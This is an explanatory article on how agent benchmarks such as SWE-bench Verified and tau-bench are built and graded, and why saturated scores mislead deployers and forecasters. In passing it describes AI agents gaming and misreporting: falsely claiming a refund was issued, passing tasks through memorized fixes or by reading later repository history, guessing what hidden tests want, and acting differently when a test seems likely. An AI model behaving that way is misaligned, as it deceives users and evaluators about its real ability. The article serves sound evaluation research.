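# Agent benchmarks and production reliability: SWE-bench Verified, tau-bench, and forecasts built on saturated tests

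## What an agent benchmark measures and what a deployer needs to know

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. It might read files, run commands or look up and change records, checking the result of each step before it chooses the next. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a procedure for scoring attempts at them. Two of the best known are SWE-bench Verified, which covers software repair, and tau-bench, which covers customer service. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Companies use the scores to judge whether an agent can do a job, and forecasters extrapolate from them to estimate how fast agents are improving. Both uses depend on assumptions that the benchmark does not test.

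### Tasks, trials and graders

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a loop to act in. Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an agent always tests the model and scaffold together, so the same model can score differently in two scaffolds. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, and a grader is the procedure that marks the trial as pass or fail.

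In a coding task adapted from one of Anthropic's illustrations, a program has a bug that lets people log in with an empty password. The agent receives the code and a description of the bug, edits the files and stops. The grader then runs one test with an empty password, another with no password at all, and the program's older tests, which check that ordinary logins still work. The trial passes only if every test passes.

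In a customer-service task, a second language model plays a customer who wants a refund. The agent has to confirm who the customer is, look up the shop's policy and issue the refund. Afterwards the grader checks the shop's database for a refund of the right amount. The agent's own account is not enough, because an agent can say it issued a refund when it didn't.

The main figure that agent benchmarks report is usually single-trial success, which is the average over all tasks of *p*, the chance that one attempt at a given task passes. Evaluators estimate it from the share of trials that pass. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that SWE-bench and tau-bench both score only the end result, not the steps taken to reach it. A refund agent that opens a stranger's account while paying the correct refund could still pass. The grader may also leave parts of the end result unchecked,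 and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that a score is no evidence about any component the grader did not check.

### What a deployer asks

A deployer is whoever puts an agent to work, such as a shop that uses one to answer its customers. An international standard defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. Princeton researchers quote that definition in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A deployer needs to know whether the agent will handle the next request acceptably, whether it will handle the same request the same way tomorrow, and how bad its failures will be. Production reliability, then, means how dependably an agent does acceptable work on the requests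 it receives in real use, with failures that are rare, foreseeable and limited in harm.

Single-trial success mostly measures how likely an agent is to handle the next request. Suppose a shop gets ten kinds of request in equal numbers, and two agents each succeed 90% of the time. Agent A handles nine kinds perfectly and always fails on the tenth. Agent B fails one time in ten on every kind. On 1,000 requests a day, each produces about 100 failures. The shop can avoid A's failures by sending the tenth kind of request to a person, but it can't do this with B, whose failures are spread across every kind. If five customers bring B the same request, the chance that it serves all five well is 59% (0.9⁵). The Princeton *Comment* draws the same contrast between failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and failures that vary from run to run.

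The 90% is also silent on severity. A reply in the wrong format and a deleted customer database each count as one failed trial. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries treat reliability, and sorted it into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether repeated runs under the same conditions give the same result
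- robustness: whether performance holds up when conditions change, for example when a customer words the request differently or a tool times out
- predictability: whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail
- safety, in the narrow sense of how much harm failures do

They say that all four are independent of capability, so a less capable agent can be very reliable within its limits. That is right for most of the capability range, but it can't be right at the very top, because an agent that passed every trial under every condition would have no inconsistency to measure.

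An agent needs to fail less often when no one checks its work. One that is right 90% of the time may work well if a person reviews its drafts, but still be unfit to act unsupervised. In a companion post of the same title, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the bar for unsupervised high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they think the kind of failure would stop mattering above that. At 1,000 requests a day, that range runs from one failure a day to one every hundred days. The figures are their judgement, and a deployer whose failures are easy to undo could reasonably accept a lower bar.

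### Five inferences from a score

Suppose an agent scores 80% on a customer-service benchmark, where the best agent a year earlier scored 60%. A shop concludes that the agent will serve most of its customers well now, and that next year's will serve nearly all of them. The conclusion needs five inferences:

1. The grader is right.
2. The skill carries over to unseen tasks.
3. One success means repeated success.
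4. The tasks resemble real requests.
5. The trend will continue.

Spelling out the steps in this way comes from educational testing. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write them as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measured scores M(F) of a set of models, together with assumptions A, support the inference I, and each assumption needs its own evidence.

**The grader is right.** This assumption fails when the grader accepts a wrong solution (a false pass) or rejects a correct one (a false fail). In the login example, a patch that blocks empty passwords but lets in anyone who types a single space would pass if no test tried a space. Anthropic describes a false fail in which the grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing property outcome validity,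 meaning that a pass indicates success at the task.

A little algebra shows what grading errors do to a score. Let *s* be the true share of trials that end in acceptable work, *a* the share of bad work that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of good work that it rejects. Then

score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

If *a* and *b* are both 10%, an agent with a true success rate of 20% scores 26%, and one with a true rate of 80% scores 74%. The same grader overstates the weak agent's success rate and understates the strong one's. False fails matter more as agents improve because there is more good work to reject.

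False fails from broken or unfair tasks also put a ceiling on the score that honest work can reach. If five tasks in a hundred demand something that their descriptions never mention and that an agent has no fair way to guess, the ceiling is 95%. A score clearly above the ceiling would suggest that the agent had seen the answers or found a way around the grader.

**The skill carries over to unseen tasks.** The best-known threat to this claim is contamination, a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. A model that fixes a bug by reproducing a memorized patch has not shown that it can fix other bugs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. According to Freiesleben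 and Zezulka, generalized accuracy can be inferred from benchmark accuracy if the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them.

A benchmark needs enough tasks to estimate an agent's pass rate precisely. If an agent passes 80% of 100 randomly drawn tasks, with one trial each, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With 500 tasks, it is about 3.5 points. Adding more tasks does not help if the model trained on all of them.

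A high benchmark score can also fail to carry over to deployment because the tasks never required the skill they were meant to test. Zhu and colleagues use the term "task validity" for the condition that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has that skill. A task fails this condition if an agent without the skill can solve it, for example by opening a file that contains the answer, or if an agent with the skill can't solve it because the task is impossible.

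**An agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time**, even if nothing has changed, because language models vary from run to run. As Agents A and B show, an average score doesn't reveal how consistent an agent is. The average combines two kinds of variation that NIST's statistical model separates: differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. Separating them takes several trials per task. For this purpose, tau-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

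Using a benchmark score to predict success in production assumes that the tasks resemble real requests. Even if every task is realistic, a different mix of requests can make the prediction wrong. Suppose an agent completes 95% of simple refunds and 65% of disputed cancellations. It scores 80% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but succeeds only 68% of the time in a shop where 90% of requests are disputed cancellations. Tasks can also differ from how people actually work, so *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that each task exercise the workflow the profession uses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Real requests are unlikely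 to contain such cues.

Often the deployed system is not the one that evaluators tested. A company may have a benchmark score for a bare model and a separate study showing that its staff catch most errors in the drafts of a product built on that model. Both results can be sound without together making a case for the product. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that separately supported inferences can be combined only if each starts from what the previous one established, for the same system, population of cases, conditions and outcome. In this example the staff study may be good evidence on its own, in which case the benchmark score adds little.

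A trend in benchmark scores can't continue past the benchmark's ceiling. The agents in the example gained 20 points in a year, and another 20 would bring the score to 100%, above the ceiling of 95%, so the curve has to flatten even if agents keep improving.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models or show progress. According to Anthropic, as a benchmark approaches saturation, only the hardest tasks remain unsolved, so a large gain in ability produces a small gain in score. Someone who read only the score could conclude that progress had stalled.

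*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If models are bunched together at a lower score, say 30%, the paper calls this stagnation, and better models may spread the scores out again. The definition does not require models to match human performance, because they can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

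They also turn the idea into an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute exp(−R²). The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, but it depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. By default, the formula replaces the number of tasks with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. For a benchmark of 500 tasks with a best score of 88% and a fifth-best of 85%, the default gives 0.92, which falls in the "very high" band. Using all 500 tasks gives 0.15, or "low". The index is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

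A saturated benchmark is also poor evidence that agents have become reliable. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, argue that errors in the answer keys hide failures that models still make. If the top agents score 94% and nobody knows exactly which tasks are broken, people may blame the benchmark for the whole missing 6% and overlook any mistakes the agents made on easy requests, which a deployer would want to find.

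### Good rankings, poor absolute measures

Benchmarks with all these faults can still rank models correctly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues this using evidence from image recognition, where models ranked in largely the same order across datasets even though their accuracy differed. Hardt calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

In the grading formula, the score rises with the true success rate as long as *a* and *b* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 100%. With both at 10%, agents with true rates of 60% and 80% score 58% and 74%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better agent still ranks first. Harder tasks or a stricter grader also often change every agent's score without changing the order.

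That protection fails when the distortion differs between agents. Contamination is the obvious case, since developers train on different data and rarely disclose all of it. Hardt compares it to an exam in which a weaker student may have crammed harder, and suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Differences in scaffolds can also change a ranking.

A deployer can't tell from a correct ranking alone whether any of the agents is reliable enough to use. The best of five agents may still fail one request in ten, in which case a shop that needs fewer than one failure in a thousand should use none of them. Ranking agents by single-trial success can also give a different order than ranking them by reliability. Agents A and B tie at 90% single-trial success, but a shop that can send one kind of request to its staff should choose A.

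## SWE-bench Verified: how it was built, and why it was abandoned

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks from the public records of twelve Python projects. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers came to report scores on it routinely when announcing new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same, because many of its hardest tasks were unfair and models had seen some of the answers. Models have since scored as high as 97%, well above what OpenAI's findings suggest a model could reach fairly.

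### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss it. Each project keeps its code in a repository. Users open an issue to report a bug or ask for a feature, and a programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this history into a benchmark in three steps:

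1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve popular Python repositories.
2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.
3. For each of these, they took the code as it stood before the fix, added only the new tests and ran them. Then they applied the rest of the pull request and ran the tests again. They kept the task only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second.

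This left 2,294 tasks. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue reported that it accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked names against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the end.

The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the original fix. It does not see that fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that came with it. After the agent finishes, the grader runs two sets of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is gone, for example by submitting a name with a line break at the end. The pass-to-pass tests check that the agent has broken nothing else, such as the handling of ordinary names. The trial passes only if every test in both sets passes.

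This method takes little work because the projects' programmers have already written the tests used for grading. But they wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well can fail. A fix that the maintainers would turn down can also pass, which is the subject of METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

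OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, and found tasks that an agent had almost no chance of passing. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

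To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python developers, who reviewed 1,699 tasks drawn at random. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either criterion. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and 68.3% were removed overall.

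That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour and chose the rest at random to reach 500. Even so, only 45 were that long. METR found that gold patches in its sample of the benchmark changed about 17 lines on average. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but said it was limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar repositories.

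The filtering roughly doubled the score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from the new set being somewhat easier, but scores also went up among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as they should when impossible tasks are removed.

### The scores

In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench, the highest score of any model Jimenez and colleagues tested. A search program chose files for it to read, and it wrote a patch in one go rather than working as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024 to 80.9% by February 2026, but only six points of that came in the last six months.

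Scores then climbed again, and in June 2026 R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a figure from the company's own documentation. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard at 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI, a company that tests models itself, ran all three in the same simple scaffold, where the model can only type commands into a terminal. First and fifth place are 1.6 points apart, a difference of eight tasks that chance alone could produce. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

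Scores from different sources are harder to compare. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% in Vals AI's simple scaffold but 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. When it upgraded its scaffold and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly with no change in the models, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

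AI labs are split over whether to report SWE-bench Verified scores. Anthropic was still publishing them in June 2026. OpenAI says that improvements on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real-world software ability, and it has recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

### The 2026 audit

OpenAI reached that position after progress slowed and it asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem that one of them flagged.

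Reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). OpenAI judged that these flaws made a task extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original fix that a correct solution does not need. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad, checking for requirements that were not in the task description. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

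The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes and includes a tool called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable should hold. Given the code `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. There are many ways to do this, but the programmer who fixed it happened to write a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file imports that function by name. If the agent's solution has no function with that name in that place, an import error stops every test in the file from running, and the trial fails even if the diagram is correct.

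In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide. Sympy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers *a*, *n* and *p* and looks for numbers *x* such that *xⁿ* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reported that the function missed the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *a* = 289 (17 × 17), *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so 0 should be among the answers. The repair is small, but the original pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when *p* is not a prime number. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, while the hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested repair correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

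Each of the 82 flawed tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024, any one of whom could have removed it. Reviewers can't easily tell from reading a test which correct solutions it will reject, because they have to imagine solutions other than the one they are shown. The 2026 reviewers had an easier job because they could focus on 138 tasks that o3 had repeatedly failed.

### A ceiling of about 83.6%

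The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model with no inside knowledge fails all of them and passes everything else, it solves 418 of the 500 tasks, a score of 83.6%.

This helps explain the slowdown, because a model that scored 80.9% without inside knowledge would have solved about 97% of the tasks it could fairly be expected to solve.

It also makes the later scores look strange. Claude Opus 5's 97.0% is 485 tasks. Even if it passed all 418 tasks outside the flawed group, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones as well. There are several ways this could happen:

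- The model remembers the original fix, or a later version of the library that contains it.
- It guesses what the tests want. The import line in the pylint test also names a function called `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows the project's naming habits might arrive at `get_annotation`.
- It does more than the issue asks. An agent that repaired everything wrong with `nthroot_mod` could pass the sympy tests without having seen them.
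- It finds the answer during the trial. A repository carries a record of its changes, and if that record runs past the date of the issue, the fix is in it. Epoch AI deletes the later history and blocks network access for this reason.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to account for 67 tasks, but skilled guesses might account for a good part of them, since a model trained on thousands of similar tasks could learn what hidden tests usually check. That would be a real ability, but of little use to someone who wants the bug fixed. The score alone isn't enough to separate these explanations; doing so would take a close reading of how the newest models pass the flawed tasks.

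The ceiling is uncertain in both directions. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and only the impossible ones set a hard limit, so the ceiling may be too low. The audit covered tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some of the 82 occasionally. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, which would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%. The top scores are above that range too.

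It may also be too high. OpenAI audited only the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble solving, so the calculation assumes that the other 362 are sound. Success on those tasks doesn't prove that o3 passed them fairly. If o3 had memorized an arbitrary function name, a task that required the name would have looked fine and escaped the audit. The 59.4% also can't be applied to all 500 tasks, since OpenAI chose the 138 because they seemed flawed.

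### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI warned in 2024 that models were likely to be contaminated, because the tasks come from public repositories that AI developers use as training data. It later noticed signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them, django-14725, use a new option called `edit_only` that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included statements that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

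The model could have learned this without seeing the benchmark, because Django's release notes describe the change. Many Django developers would know about it too. This knowledge still gives the model an unfair advantage, because an agent working on a bug that is open today can't consult the release notes of a version that doesn't exist yet.

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, its description, the gold patch and the tests. Over 15 turns it tried different prompts and strategies to get the other model to reveal details it had not been given. A judge model rated each reply for signs of contamination. Since GPT-5 knew the answers and might have given them away, another judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but OpenAI's published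 examples are not equally convincing:

Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the Django username task. It responded with the substance of the issue, the old and new patterns, and the exact line numbers of the change. The model had very likely seen the task or the pull request before, because the ID doesn't contain these details.

GPT-5.2 received the ID of another Django task and part of a sentence saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and produced the condition in the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`, though the hint had not mentioned passwords. OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 had seen the fix and did not reproduce it exactly. It placed the lines too early in the function, before Django checks whether the name has arrived under another label. Used as written, its patch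 could break logins on sites that identify people by, say, an email address.

Claude Opus 4.5 was asked about a change to Astropy, an astronomy library, and told what the change was for. It named the file and function and quoted, word for word, a comment and the lines of code beneath it. The gold patch deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy before the fix, and a model could know them from the library's source code without having seen the fix.

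OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a count. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and noted when it produced task-specific information it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model merely named the right file or function, which a programmer who knew Django well could sometimes do too.

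A comparison with other issues helps to separate memory of a task from general knowledge of a library. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a repository and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. The models could not see the code. OpenAI's o3 did best:

| Issues | o3 names the right file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% |
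| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 69% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 59% |
| Issues from other popular Python projects | 55% |

The 55% in the bottom row suggests that much of the skill is ordinary knowledge of how well-known projects are laid out. Some answers can also be found in the issue text, although o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified when Liang and colleagues left out issues that mention file paths or import statements. The seven-point gap between the top two rows may only reflect the 2024 filtering, which favoured clearly written issues. All ten models scored between 9 and 19 points lower on newer issues from the same repositories than on the original tasks. This drop is better evidence of memorisation, but another possible explanation is that the models learned the older layout of a project better than its current one.

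Liang and colleagues also deleted whole functions from files and asked models to rewrite them, giving them little more than the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of five-token sequences matched the fixed code (a token is a word or part of one). For Claude Opus 4, the match was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories.

Newer models still recall fixes while working on tasks. The security company Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on a different benchmark, which measures whether agents write safe code. The company confirmed what it calls cheating on 38 of 200 tasks, and attributed almost all of it to fixes the model had memorized in training.

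### How many points does this add?

Showing that a model has seen a task is much easier than showing that this raised its score, because a model gains nothing from remembering a fix it would have worked out anyway. If memory explains all 31 of the near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, it added roughly 6.2 points to the model's score. This estimate excludes any fair tasks that GPT-5.2 solved only because it remembered them.

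One way to test for contamination is to compare scores on old tasks with scores on tasks too new to have been in the training data. Two projects that automatically collect new GitHub issues both found much lower scores on the new tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) ran models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025, using the same scaffold for both. DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, fell from 39.7% to 21.3%. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of the newer tasks.

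These gaps of 18 and 24 points can't be attributed to contamination, because differences in task quality could also produce them. The new tasks have not been through anything like the review that removed two-thirds of the original SWE-bench, and Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some may be badly described or unsolvable. GPT-4o's score doubled when OpenAI filtered the original tasks, with no change in its training data, so a score that halves on unfiltered tasks is roughly what one would expect from an uncontaminated model.

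The new tasks also require larger changes. The gold patches in Zhang and colleagues' collection change 103 lines on average, but a few very large ones raise that figure, and the median is 24. Their agent solved 48% of the tasks that required changing fewer than five lines in a single file, and none that required changing seven or more files.

Comparisons within the new collection avoid most of this problem, and the differences there are small. Zhang and colleagues' agent resolved 22.96% of new issues from repositories that SWE-bench also uses, against 18.89% from other repositories. With only 216 tasks in the first group, that could be chance, though the SWE-bench repositories are also larger, which normally makes tasks harder. The agent did no better on issues from early 2024 than on those from early 2025, even though the older ones had been public for about a year when Claude 3.7 Sonnet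 came out. Jimenez and colleagues also found in 2023 that most models did about as well on pull requests from before 2023 as on later ones. Models seem to get little help from an issue merely having been on GitHub. That doesn't extend to the tasks in a famous benchmark, because people copy and discuss them all over the internet.

Chen and colleagues took another approach, which was to keep the tasks and disguise them. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, functions and variables, changed the order of the code and rewrote the part near the bug without changing what it does. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The bug and the tests stayed the same. All four models did worse:

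| Model | Original | Disguised | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so they probably overstate the loss on the full benchmark. Where Chen and colleagues tested the changes separately, renaming caused the largest loss, six to seven points, while rewording the issue made almost no difference. In one Django task, an agent produced the same patch with and without the changes, but with them it took 217 steps instead of 37 because it first had to explore the codebase.

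Part of the loss may occur because the disguise makes code harder to understand, even for someone who has never seen the original. Good names tell a programmer what code does, and `LedgerSuite` is a bad name for a set of database queries. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's score stayed at 17.27%. This is the right check, but a weak one, because the model solved only 19 of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes when the tasks were disguised. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, a drop small enough for random variation to mask.

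Six to eleven points is therefore a reasonable estimate for these models on the full benchmark, and probably the best available, but some of it may be due to the bad names. The estimate may not apply to the models at the top of the leaderboard. The highest undisguised score in the experiment was 72.8%, and GPT-5.4-mini scored only 46.8%, although Vals AI got 73.0% from it with the same scaffold. A stronger agent might depend less on memory because it can solve more tasks without it, but it might also remember more.

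The progress since 2024 still appears to be real. SWE-rebench has continued to collect new issues, and in the spring of 2025 the best model in Badertdinov and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1, resolved 26.7% of them. On issues filed between January 2 and March 1, 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 65.3%, according to the website AI Productivity. SWE-rebench had just dropped its limit of 80 steps per task, which accounts for some of the difference. Results also vary from month to month. A month earlier, AI-Radar reported 51.7% for the same model, but with only 48 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Even the lower figure is nearly double GPT-4.1's, on issues too recent for the model to have learned the fixes in training.

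## Patches that pass the tests but are not good enough

Most of the flaws that OpenAI's audit found in SWE-bench's tests cause them to reject correct patches. The tests also accept some patches that fix only part of a bug or break something else. They don't check whether a patch is readable or follows the project's conventions, which matters to the people who maintain the code. To measure the problem, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed. Other groups wrote stronger tests and ran old patches against them.

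### Would a maintainer merge it?

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects that supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the testing tool pytest, and one from Sphinx, which generates documentation. The three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

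The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub, with 47 gold patches mixed in. METR did not tell them which patches people had written, but acknowledges that they might have guessed. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason. In its main analysis, METR counts a patch as a success only if it passed the tests and a maintainer accepted it.

Every gold patch had once been good enough to merge, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR attributes this partly to differences of opinion about finishing touches, since the same reviewers rated the average gold patch as about 90% of the way to something they would merge. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accept on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because every gold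 patch passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of tasks and that maintainers accepted patches for about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore reject about 42% of the passing patches, even after adjusting for overly strict reviewing. METR summarizes this share as "roughly half".

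The reported standard error understates the uncertainty in the result, because METR did not include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. That figure comes from only 47 gold patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way. A baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to 30. The adjustment also assumes that reviewers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If some maintainers recognised gold patches that their project had already merged, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

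The gap is almost certainly real, since it appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the last figure may reflect that reviewer as much as the agents. METR also tried a more forgiving standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Scores were still roughly half of those from the tests.

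### Why they said no

Some of the rejected patches didn't properly fix the issue, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. SWE-bench is only meant to check behaviour, so a patch that works but is badly written is not a false pass, even though the project wouldn't accept it.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. They accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that had passed the tests without fixing the core problem. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches in the sample, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the acceptance rate barely changed. Patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, and the maintainers rejected them for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly by writing better code.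 GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

METR treats its evidence that the gap is growing as weak, which seems right for a trend based on five models. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counts only models that led the field when they came out, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could easily be zero. The results also vary by project. Test scores rose more than 20 points a year faster than acceptance rates in Sphinx and pytest, while acceptance rates rose faster in scikit-learn.

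The size of the gap matters more when METR converts the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures depend on extrapolation because most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, but METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

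METR doesn't claim that agents can't write patches that maintainers would accept. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the code-quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a new patch, because METR couldn't keep them running on old versions of the code. METR did favour the agents by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, which a project would usually require. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models that now score above 95% may do better with maintainers too.

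### Good patches that fail the tests

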